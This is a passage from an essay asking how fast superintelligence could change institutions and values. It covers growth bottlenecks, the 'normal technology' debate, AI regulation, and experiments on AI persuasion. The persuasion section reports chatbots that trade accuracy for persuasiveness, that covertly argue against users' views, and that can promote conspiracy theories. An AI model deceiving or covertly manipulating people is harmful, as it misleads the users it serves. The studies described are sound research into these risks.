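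In these simulations, growth becomes explosive only when no essential tasks are left for people to do. If AI did 95 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities but people still had to do the other 5 percent, output would rise about 3.6 times. Growth would then slow to half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the economist Coey attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to these weak links. Some critics accept that the links exist but expect them to be overcome sooner. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones does and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can explode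 despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Part of the disagreement is about how progress in different areas combines. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat technological progress as an average, so a standstill in particle physics doesn't stop mathematics. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a chain, in which one missing link can stop everything. An individual reform is more like a chain. The 1920 women's suffrage amendment to the US Constitution applied to black women in the South as well as white women, but officials there kept many black women from voting for decades. Moral change across a whole society is more like an average, since people can become much more tolerant of one another's private lives while land reform stalls. So superintelligence could considerably speed up overall moral change even if the most contested reforms remained stuck, and those may be the reforms people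 care about most.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that organisational and political change can themselves be weak links. Unlike the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, these changes depend on people's consent. A machine can till a field as well as a farmer, but if it casts a citizen's vote, it is not clear that the citizen has agreed to anything. AI can take over the work that surrounds consent, such as explaining a proposal and counting the replies, but having it consent on people's behalf would replace the institution with a different one.

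### Ways around a bottleneck

Even so, the case for expecting little difference relies too much on bottlenecks staying fixed. Amodei argues that limits that are firm in the short run become easier to get around over time. Where drug trials are slow, for example, AI might help improve the rules, reduce the need for human trials, or find a country willing to do things differently. Change has taken similar indirect routes in the past, as in Taiwan, where the spread of sugarcane seems to have led women to unbind their feet.

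Meat may be the best current example, since vegetarian campaigners have persuaded so few people. If AI helped to produce meat from cell cultures that tasted the same as ordinary meat and cost less, people could stop eating animals without first deciding that it was wrong. A ban might follow once few voters had anything to lose from it. Intelligence would then have removed an obstacle that a lack of intelligence had not caused. The argument from slow history leaves out this possibility when it moves from the causes of past delay to the effects of superintelligence. Not every practice has such a substitute, and Brown doubts that machines could have been one for slavery.

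The difficulty of coordinating should be one of the easier causes of delay to remove. In the earlier example of a village with 100 families, footbinding persisted until sixteen families agreed to stop on the same day. Finding those sixteen is hard for a reformer who goes door to door without anyone's full trust. An AI system could ask every family in confidence how many others would have to stop before it would, work out which group could start, and reveal their promises only when enough families had made them. Amodei hopes for something like this under dictatorships, which survive partly by keeping people from learning how many others share their discontent. He imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. He adds that this would work only if dictators could not block it. A government that controlled the system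 could also use people's confidential answers to find out whom to arrest.

AI could also do much of the work inside institutions. Amodei suggests that it could help judges decide cases more consistently, give people the public services they are entitled to, and watch for violations of basic rights. This would be most useful after a reform has passed, when practice lags behind the law, as it has with India's ban on untouchability. An AI official could take up every complaint on the day it arrived and could not be bribed with money. But somebody would still have to complain, and the police would still have to act.

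How far AI takes over such roles depends on what people permit as well as what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction for research jobs, which people might keep because of regulation or slow adoption even after AI could do the work. MacAskill thinks voters are unlikely to put AI in office within the decade that concerns him. That is much less reassuring over a century or two, because several generations of voters could by then have grown up taking advice from AI.

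Rules that depend on other rules are harder to change, because reformers need slow trials to find out how a new law will work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace some experiments even in the social sciences. A good enough simulation might rule out the worst designs, so a government would need, say, one trial instead of four. It probably couldn't replace that last trial, because opponents would have no reason to trust a simulation their rivals had commissioned.

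Some new institutions would not have to replace old rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect societies to face questions such as what rights digital beings should have and who may own resources in space. No generation has grown up with settled customs on these questions, and few people yet make a living from the existing arrangements. The first laws could therefore come within a few years, although the people who gained from them would then have a reason to defend them.

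Finally, Cowen and his critics argue mostly about the next ten or twenty years, but a century or two leaves time for much slower change. Charles Jones remarks in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the effects of AI can still be very large if they take 30 years instead of 5. In the illustration above, 200 years is enough for three successive reforms if each takes 60 years, five if each takes 37, or eleven if each takes 17. Five successive reforms could thoroughly change a society, even if each seemed slow to the people who lived through it.

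### Conflicts that intelligence does not settle

Conflicts of interest are a harder problem for the optimists, because the opponents of a reform would have superintelligence too. In 1785, the owners of Britain's rotten boroughs understood what they would lose under Pitt's plan. With better advisers, they would have understood it in more detail, and they could also have made better speeches and found better ways to win over undecided members of Parliament.

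A simple model of a contest shows why this matters. Suppose that reformers put R units of effort into a campaign, that defenders of the old rule put in D, and that the reformers' chance of winning is

R / (R + D)

If R is 2 and D is 8, the reformers' chance is 20 percent. If AI makes both sides a thousand times as effective, it is still 20 percent. If AI makes only the reformers ten times as effective, their chance rises to 71 percent, and if it does this only for the defenders, the reformers' chance falls to about 2 percent. In this model, AI changes the odds only if one side gets more out of it than the other. The model leaves out the possibility that one side has the better argument and people come to recognise it. Amodei relies on something like this when he writes that simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy eventually lead most people in the same direction, and that AI can make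 the logic clearer. His view resembles Sauer's and has the same weakness in cases where the people who decide are the people who gain.

Defenders of existing institutions may get more out of AI than reformers do. They often have more money, and AI costs money to run. Their task is also easier, because they need to stop a reform at only one of the many steps it has to get through. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, since someone can do great harm by breaking a single link, for example by hacking the financial system. Similarly, abolishing an institution by force or sabotage could become quick while building a better one stayed slow.

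Intelligence helps more when both sides would prefer a deal to a fight. Superintelligent negotiators might find terms that nobody had thought of, and rapid growth would make it easier to afford compensation for people who give way. When Britain abolished slavery, it paid slaveholders about 40 percent of a year's government spending. If the government had been ten times as rich and the compensation no larger, the share would have been 4 percent, and campaigners might have won the argument over money years earlier. The people who had been enslaved received nothing, so a fast settlement of this kind is not necessarily just.

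Payment works less well when the dispute is about power itself. Rulers who give up control in return for a pension have to trust their successors to keep paying it, and the successors can break that promise once the rulers can't enforce it. AI might be able to draft a better promise and monitor whether people kept it. But if it also let rulers stay in power without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, they would have much less reason to bargain.

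## How fast has society changed in response to AI so far?

ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to modern AI, came out on 30 November 2022. Customs and constitutions could not have changed much in the four years since then, but we can already see which parts of society respond first and check the best-known forecast that the response will be slow.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast that AI will transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades".

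Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and Narayanan has since put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which would make it transformative AI. Their view therefore gives little support to the idea that superintelligence would make no great difference within two centuries. If AI took about forty years to change the way people work, as electricity did, sixty years of the first century would remain. They don't try to look that far ahead, and compare themselves with someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, to be incoherent.

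### Four stages with four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages, each with its own obstacles. The table follows *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | Where progress shows | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | A large language model | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
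| Innovation (products) | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps people | Systems that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Slow learning, and worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A test score can hide the gap between an AI agent's capability and its reliability. If an agent gets 70 percent of its tasks right, and always the same ones, a company can hand it those tasks and keep the rest. If its failures are random, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* that when his team tested models from three leading companies, accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

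The stages also depend on one another, because developers learn from use. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which took three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had twenty years of development behind them and still could not drive in snow. The cars have to learn on real roads, which limits how fast they can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much social knowledge also has to be learned in the real world. Finding out whether an economic policy works means trying it on people, and they doubt that societies will or should let AI developers run such experiments quickly. Of their arguments, this one applies most directly to institutions.

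### Electric motors and adoption lags

Their main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which they take from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920.

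The first factories to buy electric motors gained little from them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, which drove every machine through belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, build on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But the change required new buildings and new ways of managing people, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. Productivity didn't rise quickly until the 1920s.

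Other technologies have also been slow to reach most of the world. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average delay of 41 years. The delay averaged 117 years for spinning machinery, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

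The lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each year later that a technology was invented. On that trend, a technology invented in 2022 would take about eight years to reach a typical country. But the trend is probably too steep, for the same reason that recent moral reforms look faster than old ones. The data end in 2023, so the average can't yet include long delays from countries still waiting for 4G, which dates from 2009. 4G also ran on phone networks that countries already had. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37, and both needed more new equipment.

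These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, which is only the first stage of the process David describes. AI chatbots reached much of the world within weeks because people already had phones and the internet. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", just as a factory owner who has bought a motor may still be decades away from rebuilding the factory around it.

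### The critics and what Narayanan changed in 2026

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will improve itself. If it does, he argues, the pace of earlier inventions is a poor basis for prediction, because inventions like the electric motor couldn't design better versions of themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in hospitals, courts and customers, and that a better design doesn't remove them. They concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds.

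They also disagree about how far AI can exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools. Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from training and tools, including AI, so better AI makes people better forecasters too. That is a fair point, but if nearly all the improvement comes from the tool, the person's contribution could become very small.

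*Lab vs. Life* raises an objection that applies more directly to the factory example. Earlier technologies forced people to reorganise their work around them, but a flexible enough AI might adapt to the work as it is. New firms or lightly regulated countries could also adopt AI early and outcompete the rest, much as Uber grew while ignoring taxi laws. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced physical labour, people could move to mental work, but it is unclear what they would do if AI replaced that too.

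The legal scholar Paul Ohm, writing for Jotwell in June 2026, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that anyone who says the coming decades will be unlike the whole history of technology ought to show why. But he objects that they pay too little attention to the power AI gives to a few companies and their political allies. A few powerful people could speed up adoption by pushing AI into institutions that would otherwise have adopted it slowly, or slow it down by keeping out uses that threaten them.

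One problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that part of it is almost impossible to dispute. They admit that many readers find it nearly tautological that AI affects society only when people use it. Their claim that these effects take decades could turn out to be false, and the evidence for it is mostly by analogy.

By July 2026 Narayanan had made the exception explicit, defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. He now thinks companies can achieve some form of self-improvement in the laboratory, but expects it to improve mainly what a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. He also argued that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, because people would gradually remove the obstacles to using them.

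He said in that talk that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, apart from a few counterexamples in narrow areas. That judgement was soon out of date. In October an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI. In December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a five-page counterexample, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*.

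These results refute his view of AI's creativity, at least in mathematics, but they are little evidence against his view of society. Mathematics has almost none of the obstacles in the later stages of his table, because nobody has to consent to a proof and a computer can often check it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the greatest acceleration in subjects of this kind.

### Many users, little reorganisation

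The number of people using AI has grown extremely fast, but the time they spend using it grew much more slowly at first. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and more than a billion people now use AI. Narayanan's slides cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. That is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a forty-hour week.

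Almost a year after ChatGPT gained more capable "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Much of the delay came from a menu that few people bothered with, which OpenAI removed in one update. Some habits that look like slow human learning may therefore disappear when products improve.

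Software engineers were among the first to use AI heavily. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product they are accountable for. He estimates that writing code was about a third of the job. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, the job would go 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are growing as the coding part shrinks, because when code is easier to produce, engineers have more projects to plan and more code to check.

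Something similar has happened in science. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, which in a forty-hour week would let them work about 1.2 times as fast. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. This is what we would expect if the slowest steps limit the overall pace, though a growing backlog also gives scientists more ideas to choose from, so they may be testing better ones.

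Employment has changed noticeably in only a few occupations. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the world's call centres employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. At the average rate so far, call centre employment would take about 36 years to halve, though the decline could speed up. The Philippine industry association, however, says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (November 2026).

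Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would imply.

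The layoff count could be too high or too low. Narayanan says that in every case his team examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. But the count also leaves out graduates whom firms decide not to hire. Even a count several times higher would be small compared with ordinary turnover. Radiology shows why a capable system need not eliminate a profession's jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are now more of them than before, partly because faster and cheaper scans increase demand.

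Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The evidence from workplaces so far mostly supports him. People use AI for parts of their old jobs, much like the factory owners who bought one large electric motor and kept the belts. The speed at which generative AI reached a billion people is less normal, and so is its effect on mathematics.

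### How quickly have rules followed?

Schools reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release and have since changed direction twice. New York City blocked the chatbot on school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. In September 2026 the city announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026). Some critics would welcome the latest restrictions. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects to treating AI as normal at all.

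National rules have also come early by historical standards. The table compares how long they took for generative AI and for three older technologies, counting from when a problem became visible or, for AI, from the release of ChatGPT.

| Technology | Starting point | First rule | First broad rule | Years to broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | Fatal explosion, 1816 | Federal act, 1838 | Federal safety standards, 1852 | 36 |
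| Cars, US | First pedestrian killed, 1899 | Connecticut speed limit, 1901 | Federal safety standards, 1966 | 67 |
| Aircraft, US | First passenger killed, 1908 | Connecticut licensing law, 1911 | Federal licensing, 1926 | 18 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | Chinese regulations, August 2023 | EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | Under 3 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the relative speed of the response to AI, because the AI row uses the fastest government in the world at each step, while the other rows follow one country. The European Union also had a head start. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 to deal with older kinds of AI, and lawmakers added general-purpose models while they were already considering the bill. The duties on those models took effect more than four years after the proposal.

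Still, governments now have regulators and laws that they lacked in 1816, and they can use those created for earlier technologies to respond to AI. For example, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there for about a month in the spring of 2023, under a privacy law that had applied since 2018.

Most of the new laws require less than the old safety standards did. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The following year he signed a milder one, which requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York State passed a similar law in December 2025. The American steamboat act of 1838 was similarly weak. It provided for inspectors but gave them no clear standards, and boilers kept exploding until Congress passed a stronger act in 1852.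 China's rules do more to control what chatbots say, and require their output to respect "core socialist values", so a rule adopted quickly isn't necessarily an improvement.

The most ambitious proposals would slow AI itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, but AI companies carried on with them. Sinha (2026) observes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears have taken over the public conversation about once a year since then. But the people voicing them have changed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI,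 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

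A law would help companies slow down together. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, much as a Chinese family that gave up footbinding alone put its daughter at a disadvantage. But rules for American companies would not bind foreign ones, which is why the employees asked for an international effort. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and a government that believes this has a strong reason not to slow down.

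David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies would be writing rules to protect themselves. The rules would apply first to Anthropic and its largest competitors, but they could also make it harder for a newcomer to catch up, so his suspicion has some basis. A demand from outsiders had won over several of the industry's leaders in less than four years, but in early December 2026 the plan had not yet become law.

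### What can four years show about a century?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. It is hard to predict the ceiling from the early part of the curve. Suppose two uses of AI each start at 1 percent of the work in some field and at first roughly double every year, but one will level off at 10 percent and the other at 90. After one year they will be at 1.8 and 2.0 percent, a difference too small for a survey to detect. After ten years they will be at 10 and 83 percent. Similarly, an observer in 1886, four years after Edison opened his power station, could not have known how electricity would change factories, let alone household work.

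Four years is also too short to see changes that depend on new generations replacing older ones. If adult life lasts sixty years, only about 7 percent of adults have been replaced since ChatGPT appeared, and almost none of the new adults grew up with AI. Values have not changed greatly so far, as both optimists and skeptics should have expected.

The evidence counts against the most extreme forecasts. Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis have not reorganised most workplaces within weeks of arriving, so ability alone does not transform society at once. Institutions also began responding to AI before a crisis forced them to. The results in mathematics make it hard to argue that AI cannot go beyond what it learned from humans.

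All of this concerns systems that fall short of superintelligence, and researchers disagree about how soon that will change. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is late by the standards of that debate but early on the scale of a century.

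Whether today's delays would persist depends on what causes them. A company that keeps AI agents away from its customer records because an agent might delete them has a good reason to wait, but only until agents are reliable. A school that keeps AI out because it wants children to learn to think for themselves may have more reason to do so as AI improves.

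## Can AI change what people believe and value?

In the imaginary reform that took 60 years, adults changing their minds within ten years saved the most time, because nobody had to wait for a new generation. Adults seldom change a settled view for good. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether conversations with AI can get them to do so, in studies with tens of thousands of people.

### What one conversation can do

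The best-known early result was about conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought evidence could do little to change these beliefs, because they meet a need for certainty or control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The treated group then spent about eight minutes chatting with a language model that answered that evidence, while a control group chatted with it about something else. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

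The main finding looks sound, although the published figures later needed correcting. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data and that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan has reproduced the result in two experiments of his own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

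Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on whether AI can change political opinions, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one side using one of eight strategies. Telling it to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best and moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

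The more persuasive a system was, the less accurate it tended to be. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and get about 30 percent of its claims wrong. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

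In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues used AI chatbots to try to change people's votes in national elections. Their 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, Waldron reports, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Chatbots also had double-digit effects on support for a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, as Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, but probably few had thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the difference,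 AI would have the most influence on new moral questions, such as what rights digital beings should have.

AI can now also out-argue the best human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and earned more if they did well. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

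The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Because people can read only so fast, it is doubtful that a far more intelligent AI would be far more persuasive by the same means. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase would add about ten points, which could decide most elections but would leave many people unconvinced. A superintelligence might also find methods that nobody has tested.

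### How much of the effect lasts?

Some researchers have tried to change attitudes that are less tied to a particular policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think about the environment, and afterwards felt warmer towards Republicans. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), AI guided people through reflection on their own views, which made them more willing to admit they might be wrong. The table shows how well these and other effects lasted.

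| What researchers measured | Time since the conversation | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | Nearly all |
| Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | A small part |
| Preference for a candidate (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | About a third |
| Policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
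| Policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | About a seventh |
| Giving to charity (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

Conspiracy beliefs may have remained weaker because the AI had answered each person's own reasons for believing, and nothing in daily life supplied new ones. Political opinions have more outside support. Someone who has changed her mind about immigration still has the same friends and reads the same newspapers, so she may well change it back.

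In the 2026 experiments on policy, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Whether such effects could add up over decades depends on what happens to the 1.9 points. Suppose that a person has a similar conversation about the same issue every ten months. If the remainder is permanent, ten conversations move her 19 points. But if only a seventh of any effect survives each interval, the total just after each conversation levels off at

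12.9 / (1 − 1/7) ≈ 15 points

and falls back to about 2 before the next one. In that case a hundred conversations achieve hardly more than two.

The evidence so far can't settle which of these is right. In the 2025 experiments, about 60 percent of the effect on policy opinions faded in the first month. If it had kept fading at that rate, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months, so the fading must slow down. A few people may have changed their minds for good, as in the surveys that Kiley and Vaisey analysed. Or the effect may keep shrinking ever more slowly, in which case about 0.7 of a point would be left after eight years. Most studies measure opinion immediately after a single exchange. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated conversations between people and AI, is an attempt to fill this gap.

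People outside experiments also rarely argue about politics with a machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The subject seldom came up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Only a third of the group had seen any mention of it after five weeks, and 60 percent had after eight.

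Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. Another group had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy. But their comparison is a little unfair because they measured the effect of the open argument within minutes. If that effect faded to a seventh, as in the British experiments, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain. An assistant that people consulted about everything for decades would also have more chances to persuade them than one they used for eight weeks.

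### When both sides have the same tools

As in the earlier model of a contest, AI that helps reformers and their opponents equally gives neither side an advantage, so even decades of persuasion might leave average opinion where it was. One side might still gain an advantage if its claims are true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The AI argued for the theory with some of them and against it with others, and the true side had no consistent advantage. But when the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Later corrections also undid the false beliefs it had produced. Truth can therefore have an advantage, but only if whoever runs the system insists on accuracy or someone corrects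 the errors afterwards. Listeners can't be relied on to notice the errors themselves, since in the 2026 British experiments people's sense that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many false claims it had made.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave power with the companies that build these systems, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. A company that refused to let its model defend some practice could bias the debate against it for as long as most people used that model. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

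### Facts, opinions and values

These experiments measured beliefs about facts, opinions about policies and candidates, feelings towards a group, and willingness to give. None measured basic values, meaning what a person cares about most when she can't have everything. A chatbot might convince someone that a basic income would not make people idle. She would then have a new opinion about the policy but might value hard work as much as before.

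Facts can still influence moral attitudes. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that factual conversations with AI durably weakened belief in these theories and made people more favourable towards Jews. This suggests that AI could speed up moral change where a prejudice rests on a false belief. It would have done less to change the behaviour of Chinese parents who already thought footbinding useless, or of the many people who thought slavery wrong and did nothing about it.

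### Machines that help people agree

A mediator, unlike a persuader, looks for something that all sides can accept. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator in the journal Science. It worked with small groups of people in Britain.

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted several possible statements on behalf of the group.
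3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the best combined ranking.
4. Members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

Group members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The members' views also moved closer together during the process, and the same system could serve thousands of groups at once. But the members had little at stake. A landlord and a tenant might both approve a statement about fair rents if their approval didn't affect the rent.

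Public bodies have started to use simpler tools. In 2025, planners in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI to sort and summarise ideas from nearly 8,000 residents, though the results were only advisory. In elections, voters so far seem willing to choose people who use AI, but not AI systems themselves. Japan's Team Mirai party grew out of a campaign for governor of Tokyo that used AI to talk with voters. It won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026 with 3.8 million votes, according to *Synthetic political actors*. Candidates who presented an AI system as the politician have done much worse. For example, "AI Steve" received 179 votes in the 2024 British parliamentary election.

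### Children, writing and other slow routes

AI may have more influence on children than on adults, because children's views have not settled. No one taught by modern chatbots as a child has reached middle age, so we can't yet observe how long the influence lasts, but simple arithmetic shows how even a weak influence could matter over two centuries.

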